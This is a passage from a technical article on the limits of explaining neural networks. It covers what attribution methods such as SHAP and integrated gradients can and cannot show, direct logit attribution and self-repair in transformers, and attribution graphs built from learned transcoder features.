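The problem arises even for a model f with a single feature x. Suppose the baseline is x = 0, the input is x = 1, and f(0) = 0. Completeness then requires the attribution to x to equal f(1).

| Model | Attribution at x = 1 | Effect of raising x to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A: f = x | 1 | +0.1 |
| B: rises steadily to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls with slope −1 | 1 | −0.1 |
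| C: rises steadily to 1 at x = 0.9, then stays flat | 1 | 0 |
| D: falls steadily to −0.1 at x = 0.9, then rises with slope 1 | 0 | +0.1 |

Models A and B have the same attribution, but raising x has opposite effects on their outputs. Model C also has that attribution, even though small changes to x around the input don't affect its output. In model D, x has an attribution of zero but still affects the output.

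These attributions are all correct. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output of A, B and C by 1, and moving it back lowers the output by 1. But the attributions contain no information about what happens when x goes above 1.

The calculation of an attribution may include information about how the output responds to changed inputs, then lose it in the sum. For model B, the gradient is 11/9 along the first nine-tenths of the integrated gradients path and −1 along the last tenth. These stretches contribute 1.1 and −0.1, which sum to 1. The last gradient alone shows that a slight increase in x lowers the output.

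Model B is not an exotic function. A neural network can produce it with two units:

B(x) = (11/9)·max(0, x) − (20/9)·max(0, x − 0.9)

### The theorem

Completeness has its usual meaning, except that the reference output is an average if there are several baseline inputs. The linearity condition concerns models that add up a separate function of each feature, f = g1(x1) + … + gn(xn). Each feature's attribution must then be the one it would get for its own function alone. Together, the two conditions completely determine the attributions for such a model:

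a_i = g_i(x_i) − average of g_i over the baseline

Integrated gradients and interventional Shapley values satisfy both conditions. Conditional Shapley values don't satisfy this kind of linearity, since they can give a share to a coin the model never uses. The theorem is about what people can infer from methods that are both complete and linear, although Caraker and colleagues describe it as proving that no method can be both.

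Bilodeau and colleagues treat the inference as a hypothesis test. Suppose someone wants to know whether slightly raising an applicant's income would raise the model's output. They know the input, the baseline, the attribution method and all the attributions, but not the model. They use a rule, possibly a random one, to turn the attributions into a yes or a no.

The rule's sensitivity is the probability that it gives a yes when the true answer is yes, and its specificity is the probability that it gives a no when the true answer is no. Both probabilities are for the worst case, meaning the lowest value over all models in the class with that true answer. Someone who ignores the attributions and says yes with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. The theorem states that no rule based on the attributions can do better:

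specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Roughly stated, this requires two assumptions. The question must concern the model's behavior in a region around the input that excludes at least part of the baseline. The class of models must also be rich enough that a given behavior inside that region can occur with many different behaviors outside it.

The result follows from comparing two additive models, one whose output rises with income near the input and one whose output falls. We can adjust their functions g_i further away, leaving both models unchanged near the input, until every feature has the same attribution in both. The rule then receives identical attributions, so it must return "yes" with the same probability, p, for both models. Its sensitivity can be at most p because of the first model, and its specificity can be at most 1 − p because of the second.

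The most natural rule is to answer yes whenever the attribution is positive. In the worst case, this rule does worse than a coin flip. Its specificity is 0 on Model B, and its sensitivity is 0 on a model with a negative attribution whose output rises near the input.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, so that readers know which assumptions the numbers depend on. This would help readers see which comparison an attribution is based on, but more careful reporting would not remove the limit, because the person in the theorem already knows the method and the baseline.

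A second attribution method may not help either. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. For additive models with the same baseline, integrated gradients and interventional Shapley values are identical, so their agreement is not independent evidence about the model.

### How often the sign misleads

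A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often people will go wrong in practice, but Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result for a simple class of polynomials. For these, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time, so the attribution is of limited use as a guide to direction. Their proof gives a slightly better lower bound, about 29%, but relies on the unstated condition that the feature averages zero over the baseline.

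These percentages depend heavily on which models one expects to meet. For example, take polynomials

f = a1·x + a2·x² + … + an·xⁿ

with a baseline of 0, an input of 1, and coefficients drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean zero. The attribution is a1 + a2 + … + an, while the slope at the input is a1 + 2·a2 + … + n·an. Their signs never disagree for straight lines, disagree about 10% of the time for quadratics, and disagree at most a sixth of the time however high the degree.

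Trained networks are not random polynomials, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested how well attributions can be used to predict which way to change a feature to get a desired change in the output, and whether a feature affects the output at all. SHAP and integrated gradients often performed close to random guessing. This is stronger evidence of a practical problem than the theorem is, because nobody designed these networks to mislead.

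The experiments included three methods that are not both complete and linear: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs near the input. The theorem doesn't prevent these methods from doing better. A nonzero gradient, by definition, gives the right direction for a small enough change, so it would distinguish model A from model B. But a customer can't always make a small change, and a larger one may take the input past the next bend.

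*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) finds a similar gap for features that a second network learned to extract from a model's activations. SHAP rankings disagreed with the effects that the researchers measured by intervening. Attributions for individual inputs predicted the direction of an effect better than global attributions did, but they predicted its importance no better once the researchers controlled for how active the features were. The statistical support is uneven, and some associations did not survive correction across repeated runs. Still, the result suggests that a method can be useful for predicting one of these and not the other, so researchers need to test them separately.

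### When an attribution is enough

If we know that a model is linear, we can use its attributions to predict the effects of changed inputs, because dividing a feature's attribution by the feature's distance from the baseline gives its coefficient. For model A, an attribution of 1 over a distance of 1 gives a slope of 1, which holds everywhere. The same calculation for model B also gives 1, but we could justify using that slope only if we knew the model was linear.

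*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes this dependence on prior knowledge explicit. Gradients are informative about linear functions and about polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients, but not about polynomials in general. The paper also shows that an explanation can be informative even if it restricts the function only in a tiny neighborhood of the input. For example, a guarantee that the output rises with x everywhere between 0.95 and 1.05 would rule out model B without revealing anything about the output at 0.5.

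Even for a linear model, an attribution that correctly answers one question can give the wrong answer to another. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews results on suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the quantity a model predicts but help it remove noise from another feature. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus background noise, and a second records only the noise. A model can recover the signal by subtracting the second reading from the first. If the readings are 5 and 2, the output is 3, and with a baseline of zero the shares are 5 and −2. These shares correctly show that the second reading affects the model's output, but they do not show that the second sensor detects the signal.

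### Attributions at many inputs

The theorem limits what one can infer from the attributions at a single input. Attributions at many inputs contain more information, but a model may still depend on a feature whose attribution is zero at every input in a dataset. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) studies this problem because scientists often average absolute SHAP values over a dataset and drop features with a low average.

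The matched coins from the section on Shapley values, which always land the same way, can show what goes wrong. Suppose the model has these outputs:

| Input | In the data? | Output | Interventional share of x1 | Share after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Yes | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| (1, 1) | Yes | 1 | 0 | −1/4 |
| (0, 1) | No | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| (1, 0) | No | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The share of x1 is zero throughout the data, yet setting x1 to 0 when both coins are 1 would raise the output from 1 to 2. In this example, x2 alone is still enough to predict every output in the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct a stronger example, with data points arranged in a ring. The first feature's share is zero everywhere on the ring, although calculating the model's outputs there requires that feature.

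In both cases, the model's outputs on combinations that never occur cancel the feature's effect on real data. To fix this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately include those combinations. They shuffle each column of the data table separately, which keeps each feature's values but breaks the links between features, and then compute SHAP values on the shuffled table. In the coin example, x1's share is then 1/4 or −1/4 at every input, so its average absolute value is 1/4.

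They prove that a small average on the shuffled data does justify dropping the feature. If the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, there are n features, and the feature's average absolute share is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature differs from the model by less than n²ε in mean squared error. With ten features and an ε of 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, or a typical error of 0.1. With an ε of 0.01, the bound is 1, which is useless because the mean squared error between two functions with outputs between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1 anyway. A similar bound, with an extra term for sampling error, holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation to SHAP values.

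This guarantee about the model is real but limited. The error is averaged over shuffled inputs, so it could be larger on a kind of input that is common in reality but rare after shuffling. Bhattacharjee and colleagues aim to make the existing practice of removing features with SHAP safer, and they don't recommend SHAP as the first choice for this task.

### Eligibility rules for cancer trials

Bilodeau and colleagues criticize a study by Liu and others for drawing this kind of conclusion from Shapley values. The study introduced Trial Pathfinder, a program for deciding which patients may enter a clinical trial. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021), the researchers used the records of 61,094 people with advanced lung cancer. They found that several common exclusion criteria had "minimal effect" on patients' risk and that relaxing criteria could double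 the number of eligible patients.

Here the players are the eligibility criteria. The value of a set of criteria is the hazard ratio among patients who meet them, which is the rate of bad outcomes on the new treatment divided by the rate on the comparison treatment. A criterion with a Shapley value near zero changes this ratio little on average. Bilodeau and colleagues object that a small attribution doesn't show that a feature has no effect.

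The objection is sound, but the theorem doesn't apply directly to this case. It concerns continuous inputs, whereas a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't, so there are no intermediate inputs where the output could bend as model B's does. The danger here comes from interactions, because opposite effects can average to zero, as with the staircase light, even though dropping the criterion would change the result.

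The researchers can check for this by recalculating the hazard ratio without the selected criteria. *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria*, a study funded by the drug company Sanofi, did so for nine trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. In one of its two databases, the method removed an average of two criteria per trial. The hazard ratio fell or stayed the same in all nine trials, with an average drop of 0.12, which favors the treatment. In the CANDOR trial, it fell from 0.94 to 0.68 after the method removed three criteria.

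This check is better evidence than the Shapley values because it measures the combined effect of the proposed change. It is probably optimistic, since the same records served to select the criteria and to test the selection. A larger problem, which no method of dividing credit can solve, is that even an exact account of how a criterion affects the hazard ratio in the records may be a poor guide to its effect in a new trial. For the ELOQUENT-2 trial, the actual hazard ratio was 0.70, but the records gave 1.59 under the trial's computable criteria. The two databases also led to different recommendations for some criteria.

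### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then evaluating the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, running the model at x = 1 and x = 1.1 shows whether that increase raises the output, and these two evaluations are enough to distinguish models A, B and C. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because it only limits what people can learn from the attributions.

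If an applicant could change several features at once, a researcher needs more evaluations to sample the many combinations of changes. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues' guarantee requires about 20,000 evaluations, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. If each extra feature multiplied the number of evaluations by the same factor, 20 features would require about 400 million.

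For a small loan model, 20,000 evaluations take little compute. Exact Shapley values for ten features require about as many, because the model's output must be averaged over, say, 20 baseline inputs for each of 1,024 sets of known features. Querying the model directly instead uses those evaluations to test the changes someone cares about.

A finite sample of tests can miss a sharp drop in the model's output in a narrow range between two tested values. A guarantee about untested inputs therefore needs either a limit on how quickly the output can change or an allowance for exceptions in small regions. The researcher also has to decide which changes to the inputs are realistic, such as whether an applicant's savings should rise with their income.

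For an image with thousands of pixels, nobody can sample every combination of changes. Researchers can ask a narrower question, such as whether the label changes when they cover one patch with the surrounding background. A few evaluations can answer that for one image, and repeating the test on other images shows how widely the answer holds.

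## Adding up the parts of a transformer's output

The attributions discussed so far divide a model's output among its input features. Researchers can also divide a transformer's output among its internal components, whose contributions the network itself adds together.

### The residual stream

A transformer first converts each token into a vector called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each with two parts. The first part contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head gives a weight to every position up to the current one, takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions, and transforms the result. The second part is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately and often has thousands of neurons.

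Each part of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, the running sum at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A part "reads" from the stream when it takes the sum as input, and "writes" to it when it adds its output.

Programmers usually implement an attention layer by stacking the results of all its heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting this matrix into one block per head gives the same total, so each head can count as a separate component. The final vector at a position is therefore

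r = e + c1 + c2 + … + cn

where e is the embedding and the c's are the outputs of all the heads and MLPs at that position. Any constant vectors that the layers add can have terms of their own.

Every token in the vocabulary has an output direction u, and the token's logit is the dot product of u with the final vector. If we leave out normalization for the moment,

logit = u·e + u·c1 + u·c2 + … + u·cn

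because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. The term u·ci is component i's direct logit attribution. To explain why a model prefers "Paris" to "Rome", we replace u with the difference between the two output directions.

Using the difference between two tokens' logits also removes the arbitrary offset that all the raw logits share. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports that GPT-2's raw logit for a target token is around −100. Most of that is the offset, so dividing the −100 among the model's components mostly accounts for the offset. The paper instead subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary first, or uses a difference between two tokens.

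*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) further splits each head's term by the tokens that supplied the head's information, to compare the contributions of two parts of a prompt. This finer sum is also exact, but it treats the attention weights as fixed when they also depend on the text.

### Why the normalization has to stay fixed

Before computing the logits, a transformer normalizes the final vector. In the usual method, layer normalization, it subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned weights and a learned constant. Elhage and colleagues note that every step except the division is the same for every input, so those steps can be folded into the output directions. The divisor, S, depends on the whole vector and therefore on every component.

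McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) state in *The Hydra Effect* that, for a simpler kind of normalization, the logits are linear in the components' outputs only if S stays at the value observed in that run. Each attribution is then u·ci/S, and the sum is exact.

Suppose normalization divides a vector by its length, and the logit is the first entry of the result. One component writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4), so the final vector is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the logit is 0.6. With the scale S frozen at 5, the attributions are 0.6 and 0. But removing the second component reduces the length to 3 and raises the logit to 1, so its attribution of zero would correctly predict the effect of removing it only if the scale stayed fixed.

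Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, work out the general formula. If S′ is the new scale and the component's own contribution changes by Δ, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·Δ

In the example, Δ is 0 and the first term is (5/3 − 1)·0.6 = 0.4. They measured this effect for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. Replacing the head's output with its output on unrelated text reduced the scale for 91% of these tokens, and replacing it with zeros reduced the scale for all of them. A smaller scale amplifies whatever remains in the stream. Across several models, this amplification offset very roughly 30% of a removed head's direct contribution.

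### The case for this sum

Direct logit attribution more plausibly describes the network than input attributions do. Its terms are vectors that the network computes for the actual prompt and adds together in the residual stream. Input attributions depend on a choice of baseline, path or value function, and may require running the model on inputs that could never occur.

Dividing up the credit also makes sense for the last step, as it did for Lewontin's bricklayers. If we subtract one component's vector from the final sum and keep the other vectors and the scale fixed, the logit falls by exactly that component's attribution. McGrath and colleagues show that this is the direct effect of replacing the component's output with zeros. So each share correctly measures a causal effect, unlike the equal split between the alarm's two switches.

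This decomposition measures each component against a baseline in which the component writes nothing. A head that writes the same vector for every prompt can therefore get a large share, even though it does nothing to distinguish one prompt from another. The share also covers only the component's direct effect on the output, and people often want to know its full effect, including its influence on later components.

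### Three heads that sum to 2

Suppose the scale stays fixed, head A adds 3 to a token's logit, head B reads A's output and adds −3, and head C adds 2. The logit is 2, and the attributions are 3, −3 and 2.

| Intervention | A | B | C | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −3 | 2 | 2 | |
| Remove A, hold B fixed | 0 | −3 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| Remove A, let B respond | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
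| Remove B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | +3 |

Removing head A has a direct effect of −3 and a total effect of 0. A's attribution of 3 matches the direct effect, but switching the head off in the running network would produce no change.

We can't predict this from the attributions because they don't include how the components are connected. If B computed its −3 from the prompt instead of from A's output, all three attributions would be the same, but removing A would lower the logit by 3 even if we let B's output change.

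A component with an attribution of zero can also have a large total effect if later components depend on it. McGrath and colleagues found that removing early layers had large total effects but almost no direct ones. Heads and MLPs at earlier positions in the text have no direct effect on the next-token logits, since their outputs can reach the final position only through attention heads in later layers.

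The sum becomes more informative when we compare two runs. When we remove A and let B respond, A's term changes by −3, B's by +3 and C's by 0. The intervention shows that the logit stays the same, and the exact sum shows that B compensates for the loss of A. Rushing and Nanda use this method on real models, with one more term for the change of scale. They calculate that term by subtracting the other changes from the total change, so the terms always add up exactly.

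### Erasure in a four-layer model

Elhage and colleagues suspected that some real components behave like B. Far more neurons write to a residual stream than it has dimensions, so it might be useful to clear information that later layers no longer need. They had seen some neurons and heads that seemed to read a vector and write its negative.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found later heads removing an earlier head's output in a four-layer transformer. They measured the fraction of one first-layer head's output that remained in the residual stream. It stayed near 1 through the first two layers, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed 90.7% of the first-layer head's output.

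Janiak and colleagues tested whether these six heads were responding to the first one by subtracting its output from the information the six heads could copy, while leaving that output in the stream. The remaining amount rose from 0.12 to 0.91. A common cause acting on all seven heads would not explain this increase, so most of the erasure depends on the first head's output.

The cancellation also appears in the attributions. Janiak and colleagues compared the model's top two predictions at each position in 30 random texts. The first head's contribution to the difference between them correlated at −0.70 with that of the erasing heads, which canceled about 61% of the first head's contribution on average.

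They then built four prompts on which the first head seemed important. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continued with "bottom". According to direct logit attribution, the head favored "bottom" over "top". But its contribution was about the same when they gave the head unrelated text as input, so it was not using the prompt to work out the answer. Switching to unrelated text greatly changed the contributions of four other heads with high attributions.

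Janiak and colleagues showed that the three-head example is realistic. They chose these prompts to expose the problem and studied one head in one small model, so their results do not establish how often attributions mislead in this way. They recommend checking attributions on prompts with different correct answers, where a constant contribution would tend to average out.

### Components that compensate

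Removing a component can also have no effect because a later component replaces its output. Suppose A writes 3 and B writes nothing, but B writes 3 whenever A is missing. Here A's contribution reaches the logit, but removing A doesn't change the logit, as with the alarm that either switch can sound. Researchers call any compensation by later components self-repair, whether those components stop canceling the removed component's output or replace it.

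McGrath and colleagues compared the direct and total effects of attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport a player was known for. They replaced each attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the effect on the model's top answer. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because the replacement might also disrupt later layers, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

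In the examples, a later attention layer contributed more after the replacement, and later MLPs that had been lowering the top answer's logit lowered it less. These responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. The pattern was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit between the layer's direct effect and the later compensation accounted for 92% of the variance.

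Rushing and Nanda studied individual heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the actual change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found some self-repair for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model compensated so much that removing a head that seemed helpful improved the prediction.

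Part of the compensation came from a few neurons that had been canceling the head's output and canceled less once that output was removed. In Llama-7B, whose layers each have 11,008 neurons, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. This neuron often differed between prompts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear explanation.

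They also warn against assuming that networks have learned to repair themselves. No model encounters a deleted head in normal use, and some of the compensation is a by-product of normalization.

### What newer studies found

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found cancellation in runs with nothing removed. They compared the vectors that different layers write using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighboring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and in some cases as low as −0.4. If both layers write equally long vectors, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second removes a fifth of what the first wrote.

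To test for a causal link, Patrawala and colleagues varied the strength of one layer's output from zero to twice its normal value. The next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion. When they removed the first layer's output, the next layer often wrote in the first layer's usual direction instead of against it. They suggest that a layer adds several possible features and the next layer removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this.

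The pattern was absent from Microsoft's Phi models and from GPT-2, the model used in much of the early research on transformer circuits. In the models that did show it, it was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, so a large attribution for an early layer is especially likely to include material that the next layer removes.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair does have a single explanation. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. Instead of deleting this signal, they turned it down gradually from its normal strength (λ = 1) to a neutral value (λ = 0), and then to its value for the opposite answer (λ = −1). They fitted a straight line to each later component's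 contribution to the correct answer:

contribution = own part + γ·λ

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. On this account, the compensating components always oppose the signal, and deleting the signal only stops this opposition.

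Head B, which cancels A, fits this description because its contribution is −3λ. Deleting A raises B's contribution from −3 to 0. If B were instead a backup that switches on only when A is missing, its contribution would also rise by 3, from 0 to 3. Halving A's output distinguishes the two cases, because the canceling head would change from −3 to −1.5, while the backup would stay at 0.

The change of scale explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures are compatible because reversing a signal doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting a head does. The claim to have found a single explanation is broader than the evidence, which comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer and from components chosen because their output directions favored or opposed words such as "true" and "false".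 This study and the one on neighboring layers relied mostly on open models from 2024, so it is still unknown how much cancellation occurs in the strongest models of 2026.

A negative attribution alone is poor evidence that a component is suppressing a particular token. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examined all the components that pushed down a token the model had rejected. A competing token had almost the same balance of negative and positive contributions as the rejected one, and removing the eight most negative components raised both tokens' logits by similar amounts. Thousands of components push every token down in every context, and selecting the most negative of tens of thousands of terms will turn up some large ones.

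Choosing components by the size of their attributions can also select too many. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studied transformers that search for a formula to fit a set of data. Direct logit attribution consistently selected larger groups of components than tests that altered the components. The researchers had to choose a cutoff for the attributions, and they acknowledge that another cutoff could have given groups of a very different size.

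### Choosing the units

The residual stream sum is exact whether its terms are layers, heads or neurons. It would still be exact if we split head C's contribution of 2 into 10 and −8, so we can't tell from exactness which units are right.

Large units can hide opposing effects. Rushing and Nanda found that the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M usually supported the correct token overall, but the neuron in that layer that compensated most for a removed head usually worked against that token. But smaller units are not necessarily more meaningful. Elhage and colleagues note that we could rotate the whole residual stream, and adjust the weights to match, without changing the model's behavior. The stream's individual coordinates are therefore arbitrary, unlike heads and neurons, which the network's architecture separates.

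In *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, Florencio and Barton (2025) compared two networks at several levels of detail. One was the standard GPT-2 small. The other had the same architecture, but they trained it from scratch with randomly reassigned token numbers, a technique meant to hide users' text from whoever runs the model. Both networks had to complete sentences like "John and Mary went out, and John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary".

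Direct logit attribution by layer and by head looked the same for both networks. Heads 6 and 9 of layer 9 contributed most to the correct name, and one head in each of layers 10 and 11 contributed negatively. But the activity of individual neurons and the results of interventions differed. When Florencio and Barton copied activations from a run on one sentence into a run on an altered version, the important steps in the standard network were concentrated in a few places and mostly finished by layer 8. In the retrained network, they were more spread out and continued through the last layers. The two leading heads also no longer had a consistently positive effect.

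Taken at face value, this means that two networks can have matching attributions for their heads and layers and still respond differently to interventions. But the match is surprising, because the heads in a layer have no natural order, and there is no reason to expect the head with the same number to do the same job in a network trained from scratch. The differences are also hard to attribute to the new token numbers, because the two networks had different training data and different random starting weights. Training several ordinary copies of GPT-2 on the same data would show how much such networks differ anyway. The study used only eight prompts, so its results need to be repeated before they can settle which units to use.

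The best units also depend on the question. In the three-head example, treating A and B as a single unit gives that unit an attribution of 0 and C an attribution of 2, which correctly predicts the effect of removing either one. The predictions hold only if nothing else uses A's output before B cancels it. If C depended on that output to write its 2, removing the combined unit would lower the logit from 2 to 0, even though the unit's attribution is 0.

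## Decompositions into learned features and weight components

Heads, layers and neurons are units a network's designers chose, and they needn't match the steps the network learned to compute. One neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and one computation may involve many neurons. Researchers have therefore started using training to find other units. One family of methods splits the network's activations into learned features, and another splits its weights into learned components.

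### Replacing MLPs with learned features

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps between a prompt and the next token. The "features" in these graphs are learned internal units, not input features such as income or debt.

To obtain the features, they train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the transformer's MLPs. Each feature takes a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries at one layer and becomes active if the result passes a threshold. An active feature contributes to the predicted output of the MLP in that layer and in every later layer. For any one MLP, the prediction is

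ŷ = a1·d1 + a2·d2 + …

where the a's are the features' activations and the d's are learned vectors. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and the MLP's real output y, and a penalty keeps most features inactive. The hope is that a hundred or so active features will be easier to understand than thousands of neurons.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its normalized error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the largest had 30 million features, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

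Replacing the transformer's MLP outputs with the predicted ones gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's top choice of next token matched the original's in 50% of test cases. The test included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases didn't inflate the figure. The test was also demanding because mistakes in early layers carry over into later ones.

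### How error nodes make the sum exact

A graph of a model that is wrong half the time would be of limited use, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. To each predicted output they add an error node, defined as

e = y − ŷ

They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights that heads give to earlier positions) and the normalization divisors at their values in the original run. The corrected model then has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on that prompt.

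Freezing these quantities makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear. The edge from feature s to a later feature t has the value a_s·w, where a_s is the activation of s and w is a weight fixed for this prompt. Other edges come from the token embeddings and the error nodes. The values of all the edges into a feature sum to its pre-threshold input, much as the components' contributions to the residual stream sum to a logit.

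This sum is exact for any set of features, good or bad. Suppose an MLP's output has the value 10 in a direction that affects a later feature.

| Features | Their contributions | Error node | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 6 + 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Random | −4 + 2 | 12 | 10 |
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The error node e is defined as whatever the features miss, so ŷ + e always equals y. Lewontin's analysis-of-variance equation also always adds up because it includes an error term.

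Error nodes show where an explanation stops, because they have no incoming edges. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a request with scrambled spelling, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

Two scores measure how much a graph depends on its error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that we can trace back to the prompt entirely through features. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", the scores were 0.80 and 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was nearly the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score was only 0.37. Single-layer transcoders tend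 to produce longer paths, and error nodes can contribute at each extra step. If features supplied 80% of the input at every step, they would account for 64% over two steps and 51% over three.

Both scores use the absolute values of the edges, so they can understate an error node's contribution. Suppose a feature receives +10 and −9 from other features and +1 from an error node. The error node supplies half of the feature's total input of 2, but only 1/20 of the input measured in absolute values.

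Neither score reflects what the graph leaves out by freezing attention. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph correctly traces this answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the attention heads found that word, presumably by attending to what had followed "Aunt" before. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

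### Testing a graph by intervening

The corrected model matches the original by construction, so Ameisen and colleagues treat its graphs as hypotheses. They test a graph by changing the activations of some features, inserting the resulting MLP outputs into the original model, and measuring the effects on later features and the answer.

In one graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path worked out the last digit from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9", and other paths estimated the size of the sum. When researchers reversed the activations of the "ends in 6" features, the features for a sum ending in 5 also weakened, while the size estimates were mostly unaffected. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, reversing the "ends in 9" features should give 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment is stronger evidence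 that the two kinds of path are separate than it is for any exact account of the arithmetic.

With attention frozen, one feature's direct effect on another depends on the same fixed weight that determined the edge in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues point out that direct edges are therefore "nearly forced to be confirmed" in such an experiment. Indirect effects are the real test. If A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A will almost inevitably weaken B, but C might not weaken in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues also usually reported the range of layers in which an intervention had the largest effect, and they often had to push features well below zero to change the answer. The edges in the case studies therefore probably look somewhat better than a typical edge would.

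A broader test covered every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. This is fairly strong evidence that the graphs identify which features affect which others, although the comparison ignored whether effects were positive or negative.

Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes to the corrected replacement model and the original. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences compounded over further layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions. The largest transcoders, which reproduced the MLPs best, did slightly worse on this test, so a smaller error term doesn't guarantee better predictions of the effects of interventions.

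*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used the method to study a range of behaviors in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring learned features, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organizations have since replicated and extended the work.

### The right output from the wrong computation

A decomposition can have zero error and still get the mechanism wrong. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a network that returns the absolute value of each input. The network handles each input separately, with one neuron for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on random data finds this solution.

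Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with 1 for the first three inputs and 0 for the rest. The original network processes this example like any other. But the transcoder learned a feature that recognized the whole example and produced the whole answer, because the penalty on active features is lower for one feature than for three. Olah calls this mismatch mechanistic unfaithfulness.

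To see why it matters, suppose that this feature adds

max(0, x1 + x2 + x3 − 2)

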